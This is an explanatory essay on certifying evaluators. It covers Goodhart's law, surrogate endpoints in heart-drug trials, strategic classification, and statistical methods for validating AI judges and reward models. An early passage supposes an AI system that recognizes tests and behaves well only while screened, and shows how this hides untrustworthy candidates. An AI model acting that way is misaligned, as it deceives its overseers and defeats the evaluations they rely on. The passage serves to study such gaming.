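In the adversarial variant, the candidates break the link. Manheim and Garrabrant connect one form of it with Campbell's law, which holds that the more a social indicator is used to make decisions, the more people will be tempted to corrupt it. Another form, the *cobra effect*, is named after a story from colonial India, where the British authorities supposedly paid for dead cobras and some people bred cobras to collect the reward. If an AI company paid evaluators for each fault they reported, some might similarly report one fault as ten.

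Gaming matters most for trustworthiness, because an untrustworthy candidate has an obvious reason to do it. In the earlier example, 2% of candidates were untrustworthy, and the screen caught 90% of them and wrongly failed 5% of the rest. Suppose the untrustworthy candidates learn to recognize the screen and behave well while it lasts, as an AI system might if it could tell a test from real use. The screen now catches only 30% of them. The chance that a candidate who passes is untrustworthy becomes

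$$\frac{0.02 \times 0.70}{0.02 \times 0.70 + 0.98 \times 0.95} = \frac{0.014}{0.945} \approx 1.5\%$$

This is about seven times the original 0.2%. Out of 10,000 candidates, 140 untrustworthy ones now pass instead of 20, but the overall pass rate rises only from 93.3% to 94.5%. In a year with 1,000 candidates, the certifier should expect 55 failures instead of 67, a difference within ordinary year-to-year variation. Even if she noticed the drop, she might take it as good news, because failures would also drop if candidates had become more honest.

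Other signs of gaming may be clearer. Scores may cluster just above the cut score, or jump soon after candidates learn how the examiners mark. The best evidence is that candidates behave differently when they know they are being tested. This is hard to establish, because a candidate who can recognize one test may recognize the next.

### Substitute outcomes in medicine

A certifier who raises scores without raising competence may do worse than waste her time. Medical researchers have found that improving a proxy can do serious harm.

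After a heart attack, patients who have extra heartbeats starting in the lower chambers of the heart run a higher risk of sudden death. MacCormick, Czanner and Faragher (2015), in *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease*, recall that regulators licensed certain drugs because they suppressed these irregular heartbeats, although nobody knew whether the drugs also saved lives.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) was designed to answer this. According to its *Preliminary report* (1989), the researchers recruited patients who had at least six extra beats an hour but mild symptoms or none. Each patient first tried one or more of the drugs encainide, flecainide and moricizine. Of 2,309 patients, 1,727 responded, and the researchers randomly assigned only these to an active drug or a placebo in the main trial. Everyone who received a drug in the main trial had therefore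 already improved on the proxy.

Over an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide died, compared with 22 of the 725 on placebo. The researchers stopped giving both drugs. In the final count, according to NEJM Journal Watch, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs (8.3%) had died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5%). The moricizine trial continued until August 1991, when the researchers stopped it early, also because of excess deaths, according to the trial record on Veeva.

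The extra beats remained a useful sign of risk. Patients whose extra beats the drugs suppressed easily were less likely to die of an irregular heartbeat than patients whose extra beats were hard to suppress, but taking the drugs was still dangerous. Similarly, a certifier who only selects candidates can use a sign that is merely correlated with competence, but if she trains candidates to show that sign, she needs to know what else the training does to them.

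*Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* (Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) uses CAST's subject to illustrate the *surrogate paradox*, in which a treatment improves a substitute outcome that is positively correlated with the true outcome, but makes the true outcome worse. None of Manheim and Garrabrant's three causal cases quite covers this, because in those cases the intervention weakens or cuts the link between metric and goal, whereas in the paradox it may also harm the goal by a separate route.

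In the year that CAST's researchers stopped giving encainide and flecainide, a statistician proposed a strict condition for substitute outcomes. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, asked that a test of whether the treatment affects the substitute also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. If x is the treatment, S(t) is the history of the substitute up to time t, and λ is the rate at which the true outcome (such as death) occurs, his main requirement is

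$$\lambda_T\{t;\,S(t),\,x\} = \lambda_T\{t;\,S(t)\}$$

Prentice requires that once we know a patient's history on the substitute, knowing which treatment she received does not change our estimate of her risk. The substitute must also predict the outcome. He stresses that a substitute is valid only for particular treatments. Blood pressure might stand in for heart disease when researchers compare drugs that lower blood pressure, but probably not when they compare drugs that lower cholesterol.

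Suppose that reviewers find an extra 0.5 serious faults per hundred cases for each extra point they score on an exam. A course then teaches them to work through a checklist of the faults that the exam covers. Their scores rise by 10 points, which would predict 5 more faults found per hundred cases. But the checklist leaves them less time to look for unexpected faults, so they miss 8 that they would otherwise have found. Overall, they find 3 fewer serious faults than before, even though higher scorers in the trained group still find more than lower scorers. Checking Prentice's condition would reveal the problem, because trained reviewers find 8 fewer faults than untrained reviewers with the same score.

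MacCormick and colleagues note that Prentice's criteria don't rule out the kind of paradox seen in the heart-drug trials. Suppose another course raises the best reviewers' scores from 80 to 95, which makes no difference to their work, and lowers middling reviewers' scores from 60 to 55, where they start to miss serious faults. The average score rises but the work gets worse, even if trained and untrained reviewers with equal scores do equally well.

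*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) sets out three conditions, from work by Parast and colleagues, that together rule out the paradox. For a training course they would be:

1. In both groups, reviewers with higher scores tend to do better work.
2. Whatever score one picks, at least as large a share of trained reviewers as of untrained ones is above it.
3. At any given score, trained reviewers do better work than untrained ones.

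The course that drops middling reviewers to 55 fails the second condition, and the checklist course fails the third. A certifier could test all three conditions by randomly assigning reviewers to a course and carefully checking their later work. She would then be observing the true outcome and would hardly need exam scores as a substitute, but the test might let her rely on them next time.

A proxy that worked in one setting may fail in another. *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* (2025) offers a statistical measure of how well a conclusion about a substitute validated in one study would hold up in a new one, but adds that researchers also need clinical judgment. A certifier who changes the course or admits different candidates faces the same question of whether the earlier validation still holds. A finding that a proxy fails can also be applied too widely. *Flecainide in Structural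 Heart Disease*, a 2026 review, argues that doctors have wrongly extended CAST's result to patients with quite different heart conditions.

When there is no data, MacCormick and colleagues recommend asking three questions from the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele: whether the treatment might harm the true outcome directly, whether the link between substitute and outcome might come from a common cause, and whether the treatment might improve the substitute in different people from those whose outcome depends on it. A certifier can ask these questions about any training program before paying for it, though the answers will be partly guesswork.

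### Whether a published requirement can survive

Some certification requirements still work after the certifier publishes them. They are exceptions to the popular form of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Research on *strategic classification* models the problem as a game in which the certifier moves first. In *Beyond Independent Manipulation* (2026), she announces a rule, and each candidate can then spend money or effort to change his observable features. He does so if passing is worth more to him than what he would spend. The certifier takes this into account when she chooses the rule.

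Suppose that a certificate is worth $10,000 to every candidate and that each faked exam point costs $1,000, so nobody will fake more than 10 points. If the certifier wants the people who would honestly score above 60, she can announce a cut score of 70, which only those people will find it worthwhile to reach. The rule separates candidates perfectly even though everybody knows it and many game it. However, a candidate who would honestly score 65 has to fake five points, and will fail if he refuses. Rejecting people for being honest is a serious flaw in a test for evaluators. The rule also breaks down if weak candidates can fake points more cheaply. At $500 a point, someone who would honestly score just over 50 can profitably reach 70.

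The economist Michael Spence had made a related point in *Job Market Signaling* (1973), that an education requirement can separate more productive people from less productive ones even if the education teaches nothing useful. In his simplest example, employers pay 2 to anyone with at least y units of such education and 1 to everyone else. Each unit costs 1 for less productive people and ½ for more productive people. Less productive people would spend y to gain 1, so they won't meet the requirement if y is more than 1. More productive people would spend only y/2, so they will meet it if y is less than 2. Any published requirement between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two groups.

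In Spence's model, a requirement separates skilled from unskilled candidates only if meeting it costs the unskilled more. A certifier might ask candidates for detailed written reasons for their verdicts on 20 difficult cases, which would take a skilled evaluator a week and an unskilled one much longer. If software that drafts the reasons cuts the unskilled candidates' cost to ½ per unit, the same as the skilled candidates', both groups will meet any requirement below 2 and neither will meet one above it, so no choice of y can tell them apart. A certifier should therefore keep checking what it would cost an incompetent candidate to pass.

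A requirement can also lead candidates to become competent. The classical models assume that a candidate can change only how qualified he looks, but *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) points out that the same actions may change both the features a certifier observes and the outcome she cares about. In that case the features still indicate the outcome, and publishing the requirement gives candidates a reason to improve.

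Whether candidates do improve depends on what else they can do. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) models people who can manipulate their score, improve or do nothing, and assumes that improvement costs more but tends to raise the score further. Suppose cheating adds 5 points for $1,000, studying adds 20 points for $4,000, and the certificate is again worth $10,000. Candidates up to 5 points short will cheat, those between 5 and 20 points short will study, and those further behind will give up. The cheats are the candidates closest to passing honestly, and they will study too if surprise checks and penalties raise the expected cost of cheating above $4,000.

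Keeping the criteria secret instead of publishing them has drawbacks. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) notes that people who don't know the rule will still try to game it. Candidates also can't study for requirements they don't know. An exam can avoid much of this if the certifier publishes the skills it covers, so that candidates know what to learn, but keeps the particular cases secret, so that they can't memorize the answers.

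This works less well for trustworthiness. An incompetent candidate who learns how the exam works may respond by studying, but an untrustworthy one who learns how a screen works will probably avoid getting caught. Spence's model suggests requirements that still disadvantage a dishonest evaluator who knows all about them. For example, a firm that agrees to let outsiders recheck any of its past reports without notice gives up a little time if it is honest, but risks its business if it has been leaving out findings.

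## Certifying an AI judge by its agreement with people

Certifying an AI judge usually starts with a few hundred outputs of the kind it will grade. People label each output, the judge grades the same outputs, and the certifier computes how often the grades match the labels. If the agreement rate is above some threshold, the certifier approves the judge.

Agreement with human labels is good evidence of a judge's accuracy only if the labels are correct. The measured agreement rate is also an estimate. If a judge matches 85% of 200 labels, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 80% to 90%.

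### Agreement beyond chance

Raw agreement misleads when one verdict is much more common than the other. Suppose people label 100 chatbot answers and find 90 acceptable and 10 harmful. An AI judge also flags 10 answers as harmful, but people flagged only 4 of these. The judge and the people agree on 4 harmful answers and 84 acceptable ones, or 88%, while a program that approved everything would agree with people on 90%.

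*Cohen's kappa* subtracts the agreement that one would expect by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the chance agreement, which is how often the two would agree if each assigned labels at random but used each label as often as before. In the example, both would say "acceptable" 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time and "harmful" 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time, so p_e is 0.82. Kappa is then (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.33. For the program that approves everything, p_e is 0.90, the same as its observed agreement, so kappa is zero. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1.

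Like the validity coefficient, kappa depends on the mix of cases as well as on the judge. A judge that correctly classifies 90% of harmful answers and 90% of acceptable ones has a kappa of 0.80 if half the answers are harmful, but 0.43 if 5% are. On a scale that Landis and Koch proposed in 1977, and that researchers still use, its agreement would drop from "substantial" to "moderate", though it recognizes each kind of answer as well as before. A certifier who sets a threshold for kappa therefore needs to test judges on roughly the mix of cases they will meet in use.

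### What a "human-like" judge has shown

One way to choose a threshold is to measure how well people agree with each other. In *Judge's Verdict*, Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues (2025) tested 54 language models as judges of 1,994 answers to questions, most of them written by other models with the help of documents. Each judge compared each answer with a reference answer known to be correct. Three trained annotators had already done the same, scoring each answer 0, 0.5 or 1.

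A model first had to reach a correlation of 0.80 with the annotators' average grade, and 36 models did. Correlation alone would pass a judge that always grades 0.3 points too low, so the second test used kappa. The annotators' kappas with each other averaged 0.801. Han and colleagues called a model "human-like" if its average kappa with the annotators was within one standard deviation of the annotators' own average, and 23 models qualified. They called another four "super-consistent" because their average kappa was more than one standard deviation above the annotators' own. All 27 received the top grade.

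The standard deviation in this test comes from only three numbers, because three annotators form three pairs. Suppose the pairs had kappas of 0.79, 0.80 and 0.81. A human-like judge would then need a kappa between about 0.79 and 0.81. If the pairs had kappas of 0.75, 0.80 and 0.85, the range would widen to about 0.76 to 0.84. A judge with a kappa of 0.77 would fail in the first case and pass in the second, only because the annotators are less consistent.

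A human-like judge may also be worse than one that is not. If three annotators each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly and make their errors independently, any two of them agree 82% of the time. A perfect judge would agree with each of them 90% of the time, and so would stand out as super-consistent. A judge that had learned to ignore the subtleties that make people disagree would also stand out as super-consistent if it agreed with the majority often enough. Han and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark cannot distinguish these two judges.

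A pass establishes that the model could replace one of these annotators on this task without much changing the pattern of agreement. The reference answer made the task much easier than most judging, because the model only had to compare two texts and did not need to know the answer beforehand.

### Twenty-one judges on three benchmarks

For *Reliability without Validity* (2026), Norman, Rivera and Hughes ran 21 judges from nine developers on three benchmarks that spring and collected about 541,000 judgments. MT-Bench has 2,391 comparisons between two chatbot answers, labeled with experts' preferences. JudgeBench has 350 items labeled for objective correctness. RewardBench has 2,981 pairs of answers, and the benchmark's makers chose the better answer in each.

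On MT-Bench, raw agreement was 34 to 41 percentage points higher than kappa for every judge. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest kappa, 0.51, with a raw agreement of 85%. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement, which they put at about a third because MT-Bench has three labels (first answer better, second better, tie). But if chance agreement were a third, a raw agreement of 85% would give a kappa of 0.77, not 0.51.

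Ties probably account for much of the difference. The raw figure leaves out comparisons that people called ties, while kappa apparently includes them. Suppose people call a quarter of comparisons ties and the judge never does. If it matches people on 85% of the rest, it matches them on 64% overall, and its kappa is about 0.42. A low kappa on MT-Bench may therefore mean mainly that the judge calls fewer ties than people do. A certifier can check this by computing both figures on the same cases. Whether it matters depends on what she wants the judge for.

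The judges' rankings changed a good deal from one benchmark to another. The table gives kappas for four of the 21 judges, with their ranks in brackets.

| Judge | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.51 (1st) | 0.84 (2nd) | 0.90 (1st) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.47 (5th) | 0.28 (20th) | 0.77 (17th) |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.43 (17th) | 0.72 (5th) | 0.83 (10th) |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.39 (20th) | 0.27 (21st) | 0.68 (19th) |

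Meta's Llama 3.3 70B moved furthest. The abstract of Norman and colleagues gives the largest move as 14 places, but their table of ranks shows 15. Some of this movement means little, because all 21 kappas on MT-Bench lie between 0.38 and 0.51, and a tiny difference can move a judge several places. On JudgeBench the kappas range from 0.27 to 0.88, and Llama's fall there reflects a real difference in performance. It was about as good as the leaders at predicting which answer experts would prefer, but far worse at picking the correct one.

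Mistral's Mixtral 8x22B came near the bottom on all three benchmarks but ranked first of the 54 judges in *Judge's Verdict*. It had written some of the answers it graded there, which may have helped if it favours its own outputs. The simpler explanation is that it had reference answers to check against. Certifying a judge on that task gives little information about how well it will grade without reference answers.

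Norman and colleagues also had 17 of the judges repeat their verdicts. Qwen 3 8B, a small model from Alibaba, was the most repeatable, with a test-retest reliability of 0.992 on MT-Bench. But when they showed it every pair in both orders, the share of its verdicts for the first answer was 19 percentage points away from the 50% expected of an impartial judge. On JudgeBench it changed its verdict on 37% of pairs when the answers swapped places. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash was also biased, by 12.5 points, despite a reliability of 0.988.

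High repeatability was to be expected because all the runs used a temperature of zero, which removes most of the randomness from a model's output. A judge that always picked the first answer would also be perfectly repeatable. Swapping the answers is an easy way to test for this bias, and a certifier who finds it can run every comparison in both orders and discard the verdicts that change.

### Changing the verdict when it should change

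Swapping the order of the answers tests whether a judge keeps its verdict when nothing important has changed. A judge that never changes its verdict would pass every such test. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, therefore ask for two measurements: how often a judge keeps its verdict after an irrelevant edit, and how often it changes its verdict after a relevant one. The second is not much use alone either, because a judge that changes its verdict after every edit would score perfectly on it.

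Their preprint applies this to one question, whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. In the sentence "The drug may reduce pain in adults with mild arthritis," replacing "adults with mild arthritis" with "adults" widens the claim's scope, and deleting "may" makes the claim stronger. Either edit could turn a justified claim into an unjustified one. Changing the format or the order of the clauses should not affect whether the claim is justified.

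One language model wrote the edits and a model from another family checked them. Three annotators then read each pair of sentences without knowing which had been edited, and decided whether the second sentence claimed more than the evidence allowed. Chen and colleagues kept an edit only if most of the annotators agreed with its intended effect, and dropped any type of edit on which the annotators agreed with each other less than 75% of the time. This left 246 of 288 relevant edits and 96 of 190 irrelevant ones. The judges came from a third group of model families, so that one model's standard of relevance could not determine the result.

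Some judges change their verdicts more readily than others, which could make them seem better at detecting relevant edits. To make the comparison fair, Chen and colleagues had each of seven judges give a graded score, then set the cut-offs so that every judge kept its verdict after at least 90% of irrelevant edits. With these cut-offs, the judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of irrelevant edits on average, and changed it after only 31.9% of relevant ones. They changed it more often when a claim became broader (38%) than when it became stronger (26%), and least often when the edit removed a hedge such as "may" (21%).

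The seven judges differed widely. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 responded to 56% of relevant edits and Meta's Llama 4 Scout to 9%. Haiku was also the least likely to give the same grade when it graded the same sentence again, while Scout nearly always did. A certifier who chose between these two by repeatability would therefore pick Scout, even though it missed far more of the relevant edits.

The study is too limited to show that AI judges in general miss two thirds of what matters. It covers a single question and seven inexpensive models, and the edits were as small as possible, often a word or two. Some judges may have detected a change but left the score alone because the change was small, and allowing more reactions to irrelevant edits would have raised the 31.9%. The set of irrelevant edits is also narrow, because the annotators could not agree on the two types that added length. A certifier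 can still reuse the design. To test a judge of medical advice, for example, she can change a safe dose to a dangerous one in some answers and only the wording in others, then count how often the verdict changes in each group.

Chen and colleagues also asked why ordinary validation had not revealed the problem, and found that many human labels are easy to predict without understanding the answers. They trained simple models on surface features such as length, punctuation and formatting, then tested whether these models could guess which of two answers was labeled better in public datasets. On the four datasets that had pairs to compare, the models were right 55% to 67% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. The highest figure was for the human votes in MT-Bench. A judge that matches 85% of those votes is therefore only about 18 points better than the simple model, though it is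 35 points better than random guessing.

Attempts to remove such clues can also backfire. RewardBench was designed to stop judges from benefiting from a preference for long answers, and as a result the rule "choose the shorter answer" is right for 60% of its pairs. In another dataset, whose labels came from how the texts were generated, the surface model was right 99.6% of the time, so a judge could agree almost perfectly with those labels without understanding the question. A certifier should test such a simple model on her own labels before giving weight to a judge's agreement with them.

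Norman and colleagues report that answer length had almost no effect on their judges' verdicts on MT-Bench. This is only partly reassuring, because length is one of many surface features, and a judge that agrees with most of the human votes will probably share some of the preferences behind them.

### When raters can reasonably differ

So far each case has had one right label. But two careful raters can reasonably disagree on many of the questions people ask AI judges, such as whether a reply is rude or a summary is complete. Guerdan and colleagues (2025) call this *rating indeterminacy*. The usual procedure hides it by making every rater choose one label and then combining the choices into a single "correct" label for each case.

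Suppose that 60 of 100 replies are clearly rude or clearly polite, and that the other 40 could fairly be called either. On the clear cases, judge A makes one mistake and judge B makes 12. On the borderline cases, A is stricter than most people and matches the majority label only 10 times, while B matches it 36 times. A agrees with the majority on 69% of all replies and B on 84%, so the usual procedure selects B. Yet A's verdict was defensible on 99 of the 100 replies, and B's on 88.

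Guerdan and colleagues propose asking raters for every label they consider reasonable, and comparing the judge's output with these sets. In the example, this would correctly favour A. It takes more of the raters' time, and it doesn't specify how the certifier wants borderline cases labelled. If she needs a strict judge, or one that draws the line where most people do, she has to say so in the instructions for both the raters and the judge. Otherwise the raters and the judge will each resolve the ambiguity in their own way, and the measured agreement will partly reflect these differences.

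The annotators in the study by Chen and colleagues disagreed in this way. One thought that describing something more precisely changes what a sentence claims, and judged that this had happened in 32 of 46 cases, while the other two hardly ever did. The instructions did not cover the point, and Chen and colleagues left these edits out of the results. That was sensible for their purpose, but a certifier who drops every disputed case will learn only how her judge handles easy cases.

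### Correcting for a judge's known errors

An imperfect judge can still give an accurate score if its error rates are known. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) describe the problem with the raw score in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of correct answers (its *sensitivity*, q₁) and rejects 70% of incorrect ones (its *specificity*, q₀). If a model answers half of all questions correctly, the judge rightly accepts 45% of the answers and wrongly accepts another 15%, so the raw score is 60%.

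With this judge, the raw score is too high for a model that is right less than 75% of the time and too low for one that is right more often. A model that is right 20% of the time appears to be right 42% of the time, and one that is right 90% of the time appears to be right 84% of the time. The true difference of 70 points between them shrinks to 42.

Lee and colleagues use a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. If p is the share of answers that the judge accepts, the estimated true accuracy is

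$$\hat\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

For the first model this gives (0.60 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.30 / 0.60, or 50%. The formula requires q₀ + q₁ to be greater than 1. If the sum is close to 1, the judge accepts incorrect answers almost as often as correct ones, and dividing by a number near zero greatly magnifies small errors.

The certifier has to estimate q₀ and q₁ from a *calibration set*, answers that both people and the judge have labelled. Other methods use such a set differently. One reports the share of calibration answers that people accepted. The basic form of *prediction-powered inference* takes the judge's score on the new answers and adds the average difference between human and judge labels in the calibration set. A third method computes how often people accepted the answers that the judge accepted and how often they accepted those it rejected, then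 applies these two rates to the judge's verdicts on the new answers.

All of these methods work if the calibration set has the same share of correct answers as the new set. The shares often differ, for example when the certifier includes many wrong answers to learn how the judge handles them. The following table shows the average result each method would give for the model that is right half the time.

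| Method | Calibration set 50% correct | Calibration set 25% correct |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw score | 60% | 60% |
| Human labels in the calibration set | 50% | 25% |
| Raw score plus average difference | 50% | 40% |
| Rates of human acceptance for each verdict | 50% | 32% |
| Correction for sensitivity and specificity | 50% | 50% |

Only the last method still works when the share of correct answers changes. When fewer answers are correct, an answer that the judge accepts is less likely to be correct, but the judge can still accept the same share of the correct answers. Lee and colleagues confirmed this pattern in simulations in which between 25% and 75% of the calibration set was correct.

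The correction still assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rate in both sets. Suppose a new model writes more persuasive wrong answers, and the judge's specificity falls from 70% to 50%. The judge now accepts 70% of the answers, and the formula, which still uses the old specificity, estimates the model's accuracy at 67% when it is actually 50%. Correcting for this shift, which the previous section described as harder to handle, requires labeling some of the new model's answers.

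The correction applies to averages. It changes a reported accuracy of 60% to 50%, but it doesn't identify which accepted answers are wrong. A certifier can therefore tolerate higher error rates in a judge that compares two models than in one that has to block individual harmful answers.

### Certification as a hypothesis test

A certifier may only need to know whether a model's failure rate is below some limit α. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, treat this as a hypothesis test. The certifier assumes that the failure rate is at or above α, and certifies the model only if the evidence against that assumption is strong enough. The aim is to keep the chance of certifying a model that fails too often below, say, 5%.

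Taking the judge's verdicts at face value can defeat this aim. Suppose the limit on the failure rate is 10%, and a lenient judge flags 60% of failures and 1% of good answers. If a model fails 12% of the time, the judge will flag only about 8% of its answers. With 10,000 verdicts, this looks like overwhelming evidence that the model is within the limit, and the model would almost certainly pass.

Feng and colleagues instead work out what share of answers the judge would flag if the model were exactly at the limit. If the judge flags a share h of failures and a share f of good answers, this comes to a = f + (h − f)α. They then subtract a margin for uncertainty. For a 5% risk of wrongly certifying a model, the model passes if the judge flags less than

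$$c = a - 1.645\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n} + \alpha^2\,\frac{h(1-h)}{m_1} + (1-\alpha)^2\,\frac{f(1-f)}{m_0}}$$

where n is the number of answers that only the judge has labelled, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of failures and good answers in the human-labelled set. The first term under the root is the uncertainty about the model's flagged share, and the other two are the uncertainty about the judge.

A better judge might flag 90% of failures and 5% of good answers. At a limit of 10%, a is then 13.5%. If people have labelled 200 answers, 20 of them failures, and the judge gives 10,000 further verdicts, the threshold c is about 10.8%. The judge would flag about that share of answers from a model with a true failure rate of 6.8%. A model with a true failure rate of 8% is within the limit but will usually not be certified.

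More verdicts from the judge would hardly help, because nearly all the uncertainty is about the judge's own error rates. If the certifier knew these exactly, c would be 12.9%, and a model with a true failure rate of up to about 9.3% would have an even chance of passing or better. Feng and colleagues call this difference the "oracle gap" and found it in every practical method that they compared. Nor does the judge add much here. If the certifier ignored it and used only her 200 human labels, a model would have an even chance of passing at a failure rate of about 6.5%. (With only 20 labelled failures, all of these figures are rough.)

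This test certifies the model, but it also gives the certifier a better way to choose a judge than requiring a fixed level of agreement. She can put each candidate's error rates into the formula and see which judge would let her recognize the most models that are good enough. With a failure limit of 10%, nine answers in ten are good even for a model at the limit, so the judge's false alarms usually matter more than the failures it misses, whereas kappa treats both kinds of disagreement alike.

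### How many human labels a judge can save

People use AI judges mainly to reduce the number of human labels they need, but the reduction can be small, and a judge can even increase the number needed. The judge discussed earlier has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%, and the model it grades is right half the time. A certifier has 200 human labels, half of them for correct answers, and unlimited verdicts from the judge. After she corrects for sensitivity and specificity, her 95% confidence interval for the model's accuracy is about 9 points either side of 50%. If she had ignored the judge and had people label 200 of the model's answers, the interval would have been about 7 points either side.

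According to Lee and colleagues, when the model being evaluated is right half the time, a judge that is equally good with correct and incorrect answers has to be right about more than 85% of each before this correction beats human labels alone. The requirement rises for models that are much better or worse. None of the seven judges they tested met it on Chatbot Arena, where users vote on which of two anonymous models gave the better answer, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, the much cheaper GPT-4.1-mini was good enough.

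Methods that assume the mix of cases hasn't changed are more efficient. The best one in the table uses the rate of human acceptance for each verdict and would give an interval of about ±5.5 points. A certifier has to choose between precision and protection against a change in the mix, unless she can draw her calibration set at random from the answers she wants to evaluate. In that case the mix is the same by design, and she can use the more efficient method.

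Even then, an unlimited number of verdicts can replace at most a share ρ² of the human labels, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true labels. In the example ρ² is 0.375, so the certifier needs at least 125 human labels to reach the precision of 200. To halve the number of labels, she would need a judge with a correlation of about 0.71.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, proved that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no method of this kind can cut the number of human labels by more than half. The simplest case is easy to check. Suppose the model is right with probability θ, which is more than ½, and the judge is right about the model's answers equally often. The largest possible value of ρ² is then

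$$\frac{2\theta - 1}{2\theta}$$

and the judge reaches it by accepting no wrong answers at all. For a model that is right 80% of the time, this is 0.375. It approaches one half as θ approaches 1 but never gets there.

The limit matters most for the newest models, because a developer who has just built the most capable model has no stronger one to judge it. A judge can still be more accurate than the model it evaluates if its task is easier. Checking a proof may be easier than finding one, and a judge with a reference answer, like those in *Judge's Verdict*, need not be able to answer the question itself. But someone has to write the reference answers, and for hard questions that may take as much work as producing the labels the judge was meant to replace.

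## Certifying judges and reward models by benchmark score

A certifier who cannot afford enough human labels of her own can look up a candidate's score on a public benchmark. Whether a higher score means a better evaluator depends on the job, which may be choosing the best of several answers, ranking competing models, or training other models. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) still treated the link between accuracy on a fixed set of preferences and performance in use as an open question. Several groups have since measured this link and found that benchmark scores predict performance much better for some jobs than for others.

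### Building and scoring a benchmark

In the original *RewardBench* (2024), a reward model scores the preferred and the rejected answer to each prompt separately. It gets a point if the preferred answer scores higher, so random guessing gives 50% accuracy.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) made the test harder. Most of its 1,865 prompts have one right answer and three wrong ones, and the reward model gets a point only if it scores the right answer highest. Random guessing now scores 25%. About 70% of the prompts are previously unreleased questions from real users, so a reward model is less likely to have been trained on them. The final score is the unweighted average across six domains.

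The method for deciding which answers are right varies by domain. For instructions such as "Answer without the letter u", a program checks the answers. For math, Malik and colleagues took the majority answer of several models and then checked every example by hand. For factual accuracy, they kept only the examples on which two language models agreed, which removed about 30%. A reward model that shares an error with both language models will therefore earn a point for it.

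The average can also hide differences in specific skills that matter to a certifier. Among the top models that Malik and colleagues list, the leading reward model averages 84.1% and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro averages 79.5%, but Gemini scores higher on math, 89.8% to 77.6%.

### Choosing answers and ranking models

In *best-of-n sampling*, a language model writes n answers to a question and a reward model picks the one it scores highest. This task closely resembles the benchmark. Malik and colleagues used Tulu 3 8B SFT, a small open model, to write 16 answers to each question from seven standard tests, and had 113 reward models each choose among them. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the average result of its choices was 0.87.

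That is a high validity coefficient, but it was measured on answers from a weak model. Malik and colleagues also tried stronger models, but too many of the 16 answers were correct, which left the reward models little to choose between. A benchmark score may be less predictive of how well a reward model picks among a leading model's answers.

A benchmark score may also be less informative in a specialized field. *PRMB* (2026), a benchmark for counselling conversations, compared its own scores and those of RewardBench 2 with the results of best-of-n sampling in counselling. The rank correlations were 0.70 for PRMB and 0.63 for RewardBench 2. The reported p-values imply that only about nine reward models were compared, too few for this difference to mean much. The sampling results were also a proxy, since they measured how closely the chosen replies resembled a real counsellor's. *Personalized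 RewardBench* (2026) makes a stronger claim, that its benchmark of individual users' preferences predicts later results significantly better than other benchmarks do.

A judge that often errs on single answers can still rank models correctly, because random errors partly cancel. Suppose people prefer model A's answer to model B's 60% of the time, and a judge matches the human preference on 65% of pairs. If its errors are random, it will pick A's answer on 0.60 × 0.65 + 0.40 × 0.35 = 53% of pairs. With 1,000 pairs, it has about a 97% chance of ranking A first. But if its errors favor B's style, it may rank B first no matter how many pairs it judges.

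Accuracy on single pairs is only a loose guide to how well a judge ranks models. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested judges on 16,038 human votes between answers from 20 models. An early version of Gemini 1.5 Pro matched 62.6% of the votes, and its ranking of the models had a correlation of 0.94 with the human ranking. Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched more of the votes, 65.3%, but its ranking had a correlation of only 0.85. With different judging instructions, Claude matched 67.3% and the correlation rose to 0.97, so a judge's score depends on its instructions as well as the model.

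### Training another model

Training makes the language model more likely to write answers that the reward model scores highly. After many rounds, its answers may be unlike any in the benchmark.

Malik and colleagues trained Tulu 3 8B SFT with each of 17 reward models and ran nine tests on each resulting model. Before this training, the model averaged 54.1. The table shows four of the reward models. Its last two columns average different sets of tests, so they are not comparable.

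| Reward model | Benchmark score | Average when it chose among 16 answers | Average of the model it trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Llama 8B Instruct | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Built on Tulu 8B, higher score | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Built on Tulu 8B, lower score | 55.6 | 51.5 | 60.7 |
| Built on Tulu 8B, trained on reversed preferences | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

The first reward model had the highest benchmark score of the 17 and chose the best answers, but training with it hardly improved the language model. The best language model was trained with a reward model that scored 17 points lower.

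Malik and colleagues give no correlation for training, but it can be calculated from their published scores. Across all 17 reward models, the benchmark score has a correlation of 0.92 with performance in choosing and 0.72 with performance in training. Three of the models were deliberately bad, and any sensible benchmark would catch them. Without those three, the correlation is 0.66 for choosing and −0.72 for training.

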